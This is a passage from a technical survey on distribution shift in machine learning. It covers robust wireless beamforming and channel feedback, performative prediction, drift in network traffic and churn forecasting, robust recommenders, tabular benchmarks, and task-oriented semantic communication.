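where $\mathsf H$ stands for the conjugate transpose. The pilots give an estimate $\hat R$. Let the ambiguity set contain every distribution with $R\preceq\hat R+\varepsilon I$, which means that no combination of the signals with weights of length 1 has more than $\varepsilon$ extra power. The error is a sum of such powers, so it is largest at $R=\hat R+\varepsilon I$, whatever the combiner. The worst-case error is therefore

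$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\|s-Wx\|^2+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Tr}(WW^{\mathsf H})+\text{constant},$$

where $\hat P$ is the distribution of the pilots. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W=\hat R_{xs}^{\mathsf H}\big(\hat R_x+\varepsilon I\big)^{-1}.$$

Here $\hat R_x$ and $\hat R_{xs}$ are the parts of $\hat R$ that describe the received signal and its relation to the transmitted one. The robust combiner differs from the ordinary one only in the term $\varepsilon I$, which adds $\varepsilon$ to the diagonal of $\hat R_x$. As with linear models and Wasserstein sets, robustness amounts to penalizing large weights.

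With one antenna on each side, a channel of $H=1$, signal power 1 and noise power 0.1, the ordinary combiner multiplies the received signal by 0.91, while the robust combiner with $\varepsilon=0.4$ multiplies it by 0.67.

| Change after the pilots | Error of ordinary combiner | Error of robust combiner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Noise five times as strong | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Phase of the channel turns by 23° | 0.24 | 0.26 |
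| Phase of the channel turns by 90° | 1.91 | 1.49 |

The second and third changes lie just inside the ambiguity set. The robust combiner does better in one case and slightly worse in the other, because DRO lowers the highest error in the set but not every error. The last change lies outside the set, and both combiners do worse than always guessing zero, which gives an error of 1. At 3.5 GHz, moving about 5 mm towards the transmitter shifts the phase of a direct path by 23°, and moving about 2 cm shifts it by 90°. Diagonal loading can compensate for stronger noise or a small error in the estimate, but a moving phone still needs frequent new pilots.

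Like most earlier robust beamformers, this derivation uses a set that limits only average products. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Beamforming* (2025) instead uses an order-1 Wasserstein set, which also accounts for other differences in the distribution's shape. Wang and colleagues stress that no single set suits every problem. They recommend total variation sets, which limit how much probability can change, when there are a few large outliers, and Wasserstein sets when every measurement may be slightly off.

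Their review also covers a robust method for estimating the channel itself. A generative network $G$ first learns to turn a short list of numbers $z$ into realistic channels. Given $n$ pilot signals $s_i$ and the received signals $x_i$, the receiver then looks for the list that explains them best:

$$\min_z\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i-G(z)\,s_i\|^2+\lambda\|z\|^2.$$

Because $z$ is much shorter than $H$, fewer pilots are enough. But the estimate is always a channel that the generator can produce, which can make it less accurate after a shift. If the generator was trained only on street channels, it may not be able to produce one close to the channel in a factory hall.

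### Where invariant features could help

Researchers have tried invariant learning on at least two wireless tasks, according to Liu and Yang. A 2021 study by Sumudu Samarakoon, Jihong Park and Mehdi Bennis used invariant risk and causal representations to choose settings for a reconfigurable intelligent surface, a panel that can redirect radio waves. A 2025 study looked at indoor localisation, which finds a device's position from radio signals. In both, one network extracts features that should not change between environments, and a second network makes the prediction from them. Liu and Yang consider the approach unsuitable for complex tasks such as precoding.

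The theory in the earlier sections suggests a reason. Precoding involves only covariate shift, so there is no unstable relation to remove, and discarding part of the channel would only lose information that the precoder needs. Localisation is more promising, because the same received signal can correspond to a different position after someone moves the furniture. This is a concept shift, and the relation between signal and position may change less for some features of the signal than for others.

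### Learned feedback and the 3GPP tests

Channel feedback has received the most attention from industry. The phone measures the channel, and a small neural network called the encoder compresses the measurement into a short message. A decoder at the base station reconstructs the channel from this message. *An Overview of the 3GPP Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists performance across different scenarios as a key consideration, along with the difficulty that the encoder and decoder may come from different manufacturers.

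3GPP's *TR 38.843 V1.2.0* (2023), a draft report on this study, defines three cases for testing a model:

1. Train and test on the same scenario.
2. Train on one scenario and test on another.
3. Train on a mixture of scenarios and test on one of them.

Scenarios can differ in site type (large urban cell, small urban cell or indoor), the share of indoor users, carrier frequency and other ways. Case 2 is an ordinary distribution shift. Case 3 is milder than domain generalisation, because the test scenario is also in the training mixture. 3GPP used simulated channels as the baseline but also allowed companies to submit results on other data.

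Learned feedback offers modest gains over the standard alternative, a codebook, which is a fixed scheme for describing channels that involves no training. For a single data stream, most companies found that learned feedback reconstructed the channel 2.6–8.8% more accurately than the codebook when messages were short, and 0.9–7% more accurately when they were long. For most companies, average data rates rose by at most 9%, even in busy cells. Even a moderate distribution shift can cancel gains of this size.

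*Attention-Infused Autoencoder for Massive MIMO CSI Compression* (2025) tested channel-feedback networks on a scenario other than the one they were trained on. With messages compressed to 1/32 of the original size, the error of ACRNet, an established network, had about 7 times the energy of the channel itself in one test and about 15 times in the other. Reporting a channel of zero would have given an error equal to the channel's energy. Training on both scenarios gave far better results, although each network then did somewhat worse on a given scenario than one trained on that scenario alone.

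A shift can also impair the tools for detecting it. 3GPP considered letting the phone run a stand-in for the base station's decoder to estimate how accurate the reconstruction was. Companies counted how often this estimate was within 0.02 of the true accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the stand-in had been trained on a different scenario, two companies found that this share dropped by 1.8% to 37.4%. One company tested another kind of monitor, which outputs an estimate of the accuracy directly. Its estimates were within the same tolerance for 61–72% of samples after training on the test scenario and for almost as many, 60–71%, after mixed training.

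A system can also avoid the problem by not training at all. *Study on Downlink CSI compression* (2025) proposes principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in a set of numbers. The phone computes these directions afresh for every report and sends them with the compressed channel. Nothing carries over from an earlier environment, and phones and base stations from different manufacturers can work together. However, sending the directions makes each message larger.

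### Tests over the air

Measured channel data is scarce, which Akrout and colleagues list as one of the main reasons for doubts about deploying learned methods. A few trials have nevertheless tested learned feedback on real radio links.

In *Large-Scale AI CSI Compression for 6G FR3*, Baik, Hwang and colleagues trained a feedback model entirely on simulated channels and then tested it at Samsung's research campus without retraining or calibration. The test ran between a rooftop station with 256 antenna ports and a device that emulated a phone, and the model achieved a data rate about 34.7% higher than an extended codebook did. This is good evidence that simulated training data can be realistic enough to be useful. But the test covered only one campus and did not include a model trained on measurements from there, so it cannot show how much accuracy the model lost by training on simulated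 channels. Conventional codebooks also perform poorly with so many antennas, so the benchmark may have been easy to beat.

*Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning* (2025) comes closer to a test across sites. The trial compared several encoder–decoder pairs, trained on indoor channels, outdoor channels or a mixture, at each of several locations. The learned system achieved higher data rates than a basic codebook, but the codebook used one precoder for the whole frequency band, while the learned system used a separate precoder for each part of the band. The paper attributes most of the gain to better compression, but the comparison does not separate that effect from the effect of using more precoders.

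### Robust training, mixed data or fine-tuning

A developer who expects the channel to change can train for the worst case, train on many kinds of channel, or update the network after the change. Wang and colleagues note that adaptive methods can generally outperform robust ones when new information is available, because the information reduces the uncertainty that a robust method has to tolerate. They count the failure to use this information among the drawbacks of robust methods, along with extra computation and lower performance when the channel does not change.

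New information is easier to use in precoding than in most of the tasks discussed so far, because fine-tuning needs no labels and the base station constantly receives channel estimates. But the station has little time to adapt. If the channel statistics change every 30 seconds, it must collect enough channel estimates and finish training in a fraction of that time, on limited hardware, or the updated network will be out of date before it can be used.

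Transfer learning and meta-learning are meant to shorten the process. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Learning-Based Physical Layer Communications*, describe a beamforming network that learned from a large simulated data set and then from a smaller set of real data, which substantially improved its accuracy. Meta-learning chooses starting parameters that need only a few updates for a new environment. These parameters can perform poorly before the updates. Liu and Yang cite a meta-learned precoder that initially reached only about half the performance it had after sufficient fine-tuning.

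Channel statistics may change within seconds for a moving phone, as it passes from one kind of fading to another, but they change more slowly around a base station because the buildings stay in place. Fine-tuning a station's network to its surroundings, perhaps overnight, therefore looks more practical than adapting to each user's channel. It would not help much with sudden events, such as a crowd gathering in front of the station.

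Mixed training takes place entirely before deployment, and simulators make it easy to add another known type of channel. A scenario that makes up a small share of the mixture may get little of the network's capacity. Zhu and colleagues describe a method that adjusts the proportions to suit the intended deployment. Knowledge of the task can also guide the choice of data. According to Liu and Yang, channel-estimation networks generalize well to other channels if the training channels have a suitable spread of power over arrival times.

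Robust training is most useful for changes that are too fast for fine-tuning and that nobody thought to include in the training mixture. It can also be combined with the other two methods, since the adversarial steps work on any set of training channels, including a mixed one. Another option is to build more of the known physics into the network. In deep unfolding, each layer performs one iteration of a conventional algorithm with some learned parameters. Liu and Yang report that such networks have performed acceptably on unseen channels without special training, though each design fits only one problem and one algorithm.

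Wireless foundation models extend mixed training. A developer trains one large network on channels from many settings and then adapts it to particular tasks. Wang and colleagues mention training these models reliably as an application of robust learning. As with CLIP, a good result at a "new" site may only mean that the training data included many similar sites. A convincing test would exclude a whole type of environment, such as factories, from training and then evaluate the model on channels measured in that environment.

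## Prediction when user behaviour changes

A video service that predicts what its users will watch can go wrong for three reasons. The mix of users may change (covariate shift), for instance when a promotion brings in more teenagers. Users' tastes may change (concept shift). Or the service may cause the change itself, because people mostly watch what it shows them. This third problem does not arise with a radio channel, which is not affected by the network that processes it.

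A change that the system causes can alter $P(X)$, $P(Y\mid X)$ or both, so one can seldom identify the cause from logged data alone. To help identify it, the service could show a random sample of users a selection made without the model. If their behaviour changes as much as everyone else's, the model is probably not the cause.

### Predictions that change their own outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra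 help. If the help works, the pupils graduate and the predictions look wrong.

Let $\mathcal D(\theta)$ be the distribution of the data after a model with parameters $\theta$ goes into use. The usual response to a shift is to retrain on the new data:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big].$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it has brought about returns the same model.

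An example from the 2020 paper, with a shop and numbers added here, shows how retraining can settle. A shop predicts whether visitors will click on an offer. Half of them have viewed the product before ($X=1$) and half have not ($X=-1$), and the predicted probability is $0.5+\theta X$. The shop displays the offer more prominently to visitors with higher predictions, so the true probability is $0.5+0.1X+0.3\,\theta X$. With squared loss and plenty of data, retraining matches the current probabilities:

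$$\theta_{t+1}=0.1+0.3\,\theta_t.$$

Starting from 0, $\theta$ goes to 0.1, 0.13, 0.139 and 0.142, and settles at $0.1/0.7\approx0.143$. The model then correctly predicts 64% for earlier viewers and 36% for the others.

Each round of retraining leaves 30% of the remaining distance. In general, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

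Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the population, meaning that changing the parameters by 1 moves the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon$ in order-1 Wasserstein distance. The loss must curve upwards by at least $\gamma$ everywhere as a function of the parameters, and its gradient must change by at most $\beta$ per unit of change in the parameters or the data. In the shop example $\gamma=\beta=2$, so the condition is $\varepsilon<1$, which holds because $\varepsilon=0.3$.

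Navigation apps can violate the condition. Suppose an app predicts the probability that a side road is clear. If the prediction is below one half, drivers stay away and the road is clear. If it is one half or above, they all take the road and it jams. Retraining alternates forever between predictions of 1 and 0 because a tiny change in the prediction near one half reroutes every driver, so no finite $\varepsilon$ exists.

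A model can be stable without having the lowest loss on the data it brings about. In the shop example, the model with the lowest such loss has $\theta=0.25$. It predicts a 75% chance of a click for earlier viewers, of whom only 67.5% click, yet its squared loss is 0.225, compared with 0.230 for the stable model. Its exaggerated predictions make visitors' behaviour more predictable, which lowers the loss by more than the exaggeration raises it. A shop might want to influence its visitors in this way even though they might not want it to.

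When $\varepsilon$ is small, every stable model is close to the best model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that for larger $\varepsilon$, the only stable model can have the highest loss of any model, even though retraining converges to it.

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ could also guide robust training. If an update changes the parameters by $s$, the resulting distribution lies within $\varepsilon s$ of the current one, so a Wasserstein set of that radius contains it. The developer would still have to estimate $\varepsilon$ from earlier updates. The basic theory also assumes that people respond to a given model the same way whenever it is deployed. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this assumption leaves out memory, a strong simplification for a service that has shaped its users' tastes for years.

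### Four years of forecasts at a mobile operator

*LEAF* (Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, 2021) studies drift in a large American mobile network. The 2023 version of the paper uses daily records from January 2018 to March 2022, with 224 measurements per base station. One data set follows the same 412 stations throughout, and another covers up to 898, growing as the operator expands its network. The task is to forecast six of the measurements 180 days ahead, because the operator needs about that long to add capacity.

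A model trained in mid-2018 to forecast download volume, and never updated, became much less accurate in April 2020, when lockdown changed where and how people used their phones. Its error fell back late that year, rose again from March 2021 and peaked around January 2022. Boosted trees, bagged trees, a nearest-neighbour method and a recurrent network all showed the same pattern. Training on a year of data instead of two weeks made little difference to the error but took 18 times as long.

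In early 2022, the error for stations with a download volume between 0.6 and 1.3 million megabytes was more than ten times the training error. Most of the worst 5% of errors came from suburban stations, where people's movements had changed after the winter break. The training set had no examples above 1.5 million megabytes, so part of the problem was covariate shift, although the paper treats all of it as concept drift.

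The paper's method, LEAF, monitors the error for a sudden change. It then finds the most influential features and the ranges of their values in which the error is largest. Before retraining, it discards some of the old examples and draws extra ones from those ranges. This resembles the reweighting in DRO, but LEAF bases the weights on errors that have already occurred.

The table shows how four retraining schedules changed the average error of a boosted-tree model on the growing network, compared with never retraining. The number of retrainings is in brackets. The LEAF column shows results when LEAF uses one group of related features to locate the errors.

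| Forecast | Every 7 days (169) | Every 30 days (39) | After detected drift (7–30) | LEAF (9–37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download volume | −40% | −31% | −31% | −32% |
| Peak active devices | −55% | −44% | −51% | −46% |
| Download speed | −27% | −21% | −22% | −23% |
| Successful connections | −48% | −40% | −44% | −44% |
| Call-drop rate | +48% | −1% | −7% | −1% |
| Gaps in voice calls | 0% | +3% | −13% | −2% |

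Weekly retraining worked best for the first four measurements but poorly for the last two, call drops and voice gaps. These come in bursts, and a model retrained on the latest 14 days can fit a burst as if it were a lasting change. Retraining less often did not reliably reduce the error, and a 180-day schedule raised it by 76% for voice gaps.

On the growing network, the results don't fully support Liu, Bronzino and colleagues' conclusion that LEAF consistently outperforms periodic and triggered retraining. Their main comparison used 30-day and 90-day schedules, but weekly retraining beats this version of LEAF on four of the six measurements. Retraining after detected drift, without LEAF's choice of examples, does about as well as LEAF or better on most of them. Using more feature groups improves LEAF's results, to −52% for active devices and −12% for voice gaps, but these figures use whichever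 number of groups worked best for each measurement. The stronger case for LEAF is that it comes fairly close to weekly retraining with a fraction of the runs.

### Customer churn after a new kind of promotion

Unlike the operator, which learns each day how much traffic it carried, a shop may wait a year to find out whether it has lost a customer. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in *Information Systems Research*, analyses such a case at a large American online retailer. The model uses 368 features from a customer's first 30 days to predict whether the customer will buy again within a year.

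The training data came from customers who joined between January and September 2012. In October 2012 the company launched its first "buy one, get two free" promotion; it had never before offered more than 20% off. When the company built the model in September 2013, customers who had joined since the promotion did not yet have labels. For customers who joined after the promotion, a neural network's AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.676, and XGBoost's fell from 0.736 to 0.686.

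Both the customers and the way their records relate to churn seem to have changed. In a two-dimensional map of the features, customers from before and after the promotion barely overlap. A model trained on the old customers predicted a higher risk of churn for those offered large discounts by email, while a model trained on the new customers predicted a lower risk.

Duan and colleagues designed an ambiguity set for both kinds of change. For a model $\theta_i$ trained on one group of source data $S_i$, such as one period, the inner step looks for a distribution $H$ that maximises

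$$\mathbb{E}_H[\ell(\theta_i)]-\gamma_1 C_{\text{cov}}(S_i,H)-\gamma_2 C_{\text{conc}}(S_i,H).$$

The first penalty is a transport cost that limits how far examples can move in the network's feature space and forbids changing their labels. The second is the loss of a model trained on a different source group. The search therefore favours examples that the first model gets wrong and the other model gets right, and training adds these to the original data. The procedure chooses $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ by leaving out one source group at a time.

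The table gives the AUROC of neural networks for customers who joined in two of the six months tested, and the average over all six.

| Training method | September 2013 | December 2013 | Six-month average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.733 | 0.617 | 0.659 |
| IRM | 0.744 | 0.634 | 0.662 |
| Group DRO | 0.732 | 0.642 | 0.670 |
| DRO with both penalties | 0.769 | 0.650 | 0.689 |

The new method came first in every month, and its average gain of 0.030 is large compared with those of Group DRO and IRM. But the reason for the gain is uncertain. The gain was largest in September 2013, when the ordinary network did as well as it had before the promotion. This suggests that the extra examples helped partly by reducing overfitting in general. The second penalty can also represent only disagreements between groups in the training data, and all of those customers had joined before the promotion.

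The comparison of robust methods also left out XGBoost, which, with ordinary training, had scored 0.010 higher than the network. It didn't include retraining either, although customers from the first month of the promotion would have had labels by November 2013, in time to improve predictions for the last months of the test.

### Robust and invariant recommendation

A recommender gives each user $u$ and item $j$ a score $s_{uj}$ and shows the items with the highest scores. Ordinary training mostly fits the largest groups of users, and feedback can make this worse. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of users, and each month half of them leave because the recommendations are poor, while only 20% of the majority leave. The minority's share falls to 13.5% after one month and 9% after two, so it counts for even less when the model is retrained.

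In 2022 Hongyi Wen and colleagues simulated the feedback between a recommender and its users, and found that ordinary training widened the performance gap between user groups over time. Group DRO, applied to user groups instead of image groups, puts more weight on the group with the highest loss. Wen and colleagues adapted it to recommendation data, in which many groups appear so rarely that estimates of their losses fluctuate between batches.

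Many recommenders already use a form of DRO without the name. Their training data show what a user chose, and the items the user did not choose serve as negative examples. For a chosen item $i$ and $N$ negatives, one common version of the softmax loss, multiplied by its temperature $\tau$, is

$$-s_{ui}+\tau\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j}e^{s_{uj}/\tau}\Big)+\text{constant}.$$

The second term is the entropic risk from the KL dual. With $P$ for the uniform distribution over the negatives, it equals

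$$\max_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_{j\sim Q}[s_{uj}]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\big\}.$$

The loss therefore trains the recommender against the worst mix of negatives, and a lower temperature allows a more extreme mix. If three negatives have scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the first gets 50% of the weight at $\tau=1$ and 94% at $\tau=0.2$.

Junkang Wu and colleagues pointed out this connection in 2023. It helps explain why the temperature matters so much, but the protection only covers changes in the competing items, not changes in the user's taste. Like DRO in general, the loss is also sensitive to bad data. A user may have passed over an item only because it never appeared on the screen. If the user would have liked that item, its score is probably high, so the loss pushes hardest against it.

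Invariant preference learning tries to separate users' lasting tastes from the effects of circumstances, such as an item's position on the page. Logs seldom record those circumstances, so a 2022 method by Zimu Wang and colleagues groups interactions into inferred environments. It alternates between assigning each interaction to the environment that fits it best and refitting two sets of user and item features, one shared by all environments and one that depends on the environment. It uses only the shared set for new predictions.

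Researchers usually test such methods by training them on ratings of items that users chose and testing them on ratings of items picked at random. Yahoo's R3 music data and Coat, a small data set about clothing, both allow this. The training and test ratings differ in how the items were selected, so a good result shows that a method can correct for selective exposure, but it gives little evidence of whether the method can follow a change in taste.

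Causal representation learning addresses that problem when a recorded cause of the taste has changed. If a user's income rises, for example, her interest in expensive restaurants may grow while her liking for spicy food stays the same. In 2022, Wenjie Wang and colleagues proposed a model that represents preferences that depend on a user's recorded features separately from those that do not. When the features change, the model updates the first group, reducing the influence of outdated interactions on it, and keeps the second. This works only if the change is recorded and the causal graph correctly shows which preferences depend on it. If tastes change for an unrecorded reason, the system has to learn the new tastes from new behaviour.

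### Whether rankings of methods survive drift

Most comparisons of methods for tabular data use random splits, in which training and test examples come from the same period. TabReD, a benchmark by Rubachev and colleagues, instead uses earlier data for training and later data for testing. Its eight data sets come from Kaggle competitions and from services such as food delivery and navigation. The table gives the AUROC for the three that concern people's decisions or their repayment of loans.

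| Method | Buys home insurance | Redeems a discount offer | Defaults on a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.960 | 0.576 | 0.867 |
| Plain neural network | 0.950 | 0.602 | 0.855 |
| Network with numerical embeddings | 0.962 | 0.596 | 0.857 |
| TabR, which looks up similar training examples | 0.949 | 0.594 | 0.850 |
| CORAL | 0.950 | 0.600 | 0.855 |
| Last layer retrained on recent data | 0.950 | 0.601 | 0.855 |

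The last two rows show methods meant to handle the drift. CORAL treated nine successive periods as domains and aligned their features, and the other method retrained the network's last layer on the most recent 20% of the training data. Neither improved on the plain network, here or over all eight data sets.

Rubachev and colleagues tested four methods on both random and time-based splits of the same data to isolate the effect of the split. The ranking changed on some data sets, and XGBoost's lead over the neural networks shrank on most of them. Methods that look up similar training examples had beaten boosted trees on earlier benchmarks, but ranked well below them on TabReD. This may be because old examples are less useful for predicting new cases, though TabReD's many correlated and noisy features could also explain the result.

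The simplest strong methods still ranked highest. Averaged over the eight data sets, an ensemble of networks with numerical embeddings came first, closely followed by the three standard boosted-tree methods. A developer can therefore use a random-split benchmark to find reasonable candidates, but not to choose between them.

Drift can occur without a rise in error. On the loan data, the error sometimes fell over time even as the data moved away from the training set. The later cases may have been easier to predict, and a model trained on data from that period could have done better still.

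More training data can make it harder to choose a model. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) used four TabReD tasks and four others, with up to about ten million training examples. It compared choosing each model's settings and stopping point on held-out data from the training period with choosing them on data from a later period. Below roughly a million examples, the choice of validation data made little difference. Above that, neural networks chosen on data from the training period often kept improving on that period while getting worse on later data. Boosted trees were less affected.

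Networks chosen on later data generally improved or held steady. About 100,000 parameters were enough for most tasks under drift, whereas larger networks kept doing better in tests on the training period. The most recent labelled data may therefore be more useful for choosing a model than for training it.

That advice is harder to apply to tabular foundation models, which read labelled examples as context and normally have no separate validation step. In an experiment on flight delays, the main training data came only from March to December 2020 and the test data from 2024. Adding labelled flights from 2023 to the context improved a foundation model's predictions, but the predictions still got worse as the number of 2020 flights grew.

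### Retraining or robust training

As with wireless systems, retraining should usually work better than robust training if the new data arrive in time, and here those data must include labels. Retraining requires computing time, recent labels and a check that the new model is better than the old one every time it is done. The operator's call-drop forecasts show that this check matters.

Retraining a model only when something has changed reduces the number of retraining runs. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compared this approach with a company's monthly retraining of its capacity forecasts. Retraining on change was about as accurate in most cases and sometimes more accurate, with fewer updates. *ADORN* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to decide when to retrain traffic models in a mobile network. Always retraining, eight times per episode, was more accurate, but the learned policy came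 close with far fewer retrainings. ADORN also keeps a separate model for each traffic state, so it does not have to relearn a pattern that returns.

Some changes do not require a new model. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) leaves the forecaster as it is and corrects its output with a technique from control engineering. The correction depends on the latest error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. If forecasts for a cell have been too low all week, the correction raises the next one. This takes little computation, but it works only when the true value becomes known soon after each forecast.

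None of these options helps much when labels take a year to arrive. Even with monthly retraining, the retailer could learn only from customers who had joined at least twelve months earlier. Robust training needs no labels from the new period, so it is most attractive during that wait. It takes extra computation and tuning, and it can lower accuracy if the expected change never comes, a loss that Duan and colleagues compare to an insurance premium. Their test showed no such loss, as the robust network scored higher than the ordinary one in every month. Its average of 0.689 was still well below the 0.729 that the ordinary network had reached before the promotion.

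The two approaches also respond differently to changes that the system itself causes. Frequent retraining speeds up the feedback between a model and its users, which settles sooner in the shop example and swings faster in the navigation example. A robust model that stays in place for longer gives users fewer changes to react to, but it cannot learn how they have responded.

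## When the meaning of the task changes

The online retailer wanted to predict whether a customer would buy again, both before and after its promotion. Sometimes the developer's aim changes too. A bank may redefine default, or a wildlife camera may photograph a species that has no label yet. A factory camera trained to recognise the shape of a part may have to report the part's colour from the same pictures.

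### Redefined labels and new classes

Suppose a new rule changes the label of 15% of items. A classifier that was perfect under the old rule now scores 85%. With two classes, a classifier that was right 90% of the time on every kind of item would score

$$0.85\times0.9+0.15\times0.1=0.78.$$

It loses 12 points instead of 15, because some of its old mistakes have become correct answers.

A redefinition is a pure concept shift and cannot be detected from source data. Two banks could have identical records today and adopt different definitions tomorrow. Any method that uses only today's records would give both banks the same classifier, although they will need different ones.

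Robust optimisation does not solve this problem. Suppose the ambiguity set contains every rule that relabels at most 15% of items, and let $d$ be the share of items on which a classifier departs from the old rule. The worst new rule relabels 15% of all items, chosen from those where the classifier agrees with the old rule, so the worst-case error is $d+0.15$ (capped at 1). This is lowest at $d=0$, so robust optimisation returns the old classifier. Hedging against a new rule helps only if the developer knows something about which items it will affect.

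Organisations usually change definitions on purpose. If the bank has kept each borrower's monthly payment records, it can relabel old loans under the new rule and retrain at once. Raising the threshold for default from three missed months to four can only turn defaulters into non-defaulters, so with 100,000 loans and a default rate of 5%, the bank needs to check only 5,000. A bank that stored only "default" or "no default" has to wait for new loans to mature. Other changes happen without notice, such as when annotators gradually apply a rule more strictly. In a random sample of 200 freshly labelled items, about 30 labels would then have changed, which is enough to reveal the problem but perhaps not to learn the new boundary.

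Another remedy is to make the definition part of the input. Given a task description $T$, $P(Y\mid X,T)$ can stay the same even when a new definition changes $P(Y\mid X)$, just as recording a hidden variable can turn concept shift into covariate shift. The language models that followed written definitions of terrorism worked this way and needed no retraining. However, the model must have learned from many definitions, and an unusual new one may still fall outside its training distribution.

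New classes limit accuracy in a different way. A classifier with ten possible answers is wrong about every member of an eleventh class, so if that class makes up 20% of the target data, accuracy cannot exceed 80%. Reweighting cannot help, just as it could not with the new phone tariff. At best, the model can recognise that an input fits none of the known classes and decline to answer.

### What an encoder throws away

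A new question about old data is harmless if the data are still available, because someone can label a few pictures by colour and train a second classifier. It is a much bigger problem if the system has already discarded the colour. Task-oriented communication deliberately discards information that the task doesn't need. For example, a cheap camera cannot run a large neural network, so a small encoder on the device extracts the features needed for the task and sends only those to a server, which works out the answer. Semantic communication is a broader term for systems designed to convey meaning instead of reproducing every bit, including those that reconstruct a whole sentence or picture.

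The limit on such systems is easy to derive. Let each picture consist of two independent fair coin flips, a shape $S$ and a colour $C$. The encoder's message $Z$ depends only on the shape, and the server receives a noisy version $\hat Z$. Mutual information cannot increase along this chain, so

$$I(C;\hat Z)\le I(C;Z)\le I(C;S)=0.$$

Both colours remain equally likely whatever the server receives, so any receiver that has to name the colour is right 50% of the time. A bigger model on the server, more labelled examples or a perfect radio link would not improve this accuracy.

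If shape and colour were related, so that knowing the shape gave the right colour 80% of the time, the server could reach 80%. In general its accuracy cannot exceed

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_y P(y\mid\hat Z)\Big].$$

Only changing the encoder can raise this ceiling. Sending the colour as well may require little extra communication. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes about 3.3 bits, and identifying one of two colours takes 1 more, so the message grows by 30%. But any encoder that gives two different inputs the same message will fail if the task is to tell them apart, so complete protection against new questions would require sending everything, which task-oriented communication is meant to avoid. A more practical choice is to list the questions the server might plausibly ask and train the encoder for the worst of them, or to keep the original pictures on the device for a while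 so that a new encoder can reprocess them.

### Invariant features over a radio link

Early work on distribution shift in these systems assumed that the task itself would stay the same. Li, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck*, combined compression with invariant risk minimisation. With $D$ for the training domain, their objective is

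$$\min\ -I(Y;\hat Z)+\beta\,I(X;\hat Z)+\lambda\,I(Y;D\mid\hat Z).$$

The first term rewards messages that are informative about the label, and the second penalises information about the input in general. The third is zero when the relation between the received features and the label is the same in every domain. Training replaces this third term with a gradient penalty similar to IRMv1's.

Compression is attractive because dropping a spurious feature should both shorten the message and protect against a new domain, but compression alone may drop the wrong feature. In Colored MNIST, the colour takes fewer bits than the shape of the digit, so an encoder trained to keep messages short may send the colour instead of the shape.

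Li and colleagues tested this on coloured digits, with colour reversed as in the original experiment, and on pictures of objects against coloured backgrounds. The table gives accuracy in the new domain when the maximum signal power is ten times the noise power.

| Training | Coloured digits | Coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.4% | 71.9% |
| With compression | 18.2% | 75.4% |
| With invariance | 62.6% | 83.2% |
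| With both | 64.6% | 87.4% |
| Ordinary, on data like the test data | 72.1% | 90.2% |

Invariance accounted for most of the improvement on both data sets. On the digits, the ordinary system performed worse as the radio link improved, because the misleading colour reached the server more accurately.

Li and colleagues chose the settings using data from the test domain, which makes their results optimistic. On similar coloured digits, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that IRM's advantage disappeared when they chose the settings using data from the training domains. Li and colleagues report that accuracy was stable over a wide range of settings, which weakens the objection but does not remove it.

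Their second method deals with unknown classes, which they call "semantic shift". During training, it pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart. The server then stores a bell curve for each class and rejects any input whose features fit none of the curves. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and mixed in pictures from other collections. Over a good link, the AUROC, the chance that the method rates an unknown picture as more suspicious than a known one, was 0.964 for LSUN pictures and 0.986 for ImageNet pictures. The better of two older methods reached 0.890 and 0.936.

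Adding the detector slightly lowered accuracy in the new domain, from 68.6% to 66.1% on the coloured digits over a good link. The unknown pictures in that test were photographs from LSUN and ImageNet, which look nothing like coloured digits. Unfamiliar handwritten symbols would have been a harder and more realistic test.

Neither method helps when the task itself changes. If the server must now report the colour of familiar digits, their features still fit the known classes, so the detector doesn't flag them. The better the encoder has learned to ignore colour, the less information the server has for the new task. Invariance protects the old task by discarding information that another task may need, so a developer has to decide whether the inputs or the task are more likely to change.

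### WaSeCom: robustness to two kinds of noise

*WaSeCom*, a more recent system, uses Wasserstein DRO. Le, Wanasekara and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Distributionally Robust Wireless Semantic Communication with Large AI Models*, which appeared in 2025 and has since been accepted by the *IEEE Journal on Selected Areas in Communications*. They argue that earlier systems depend on architectures built for one kind of data and cope poorly with different kinds of noise.

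The framework has two Wasserstein ambiguity sets. One covers semantic errors, which arise when the system extracts the meaning of its input imperfectly, and the other covers errors that the radio channel adds. Separating them makes sense because the two kinds of error can vary independently. For example, a blurred picture may be sent over an excellent link. A single set would also have to measure changes in pixels and changes in the radio signal on the same scale.

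The training loops prepare the networks for both kinds of damaging change. Le and colleagues also prove a bound on the trained system's performance on new data.

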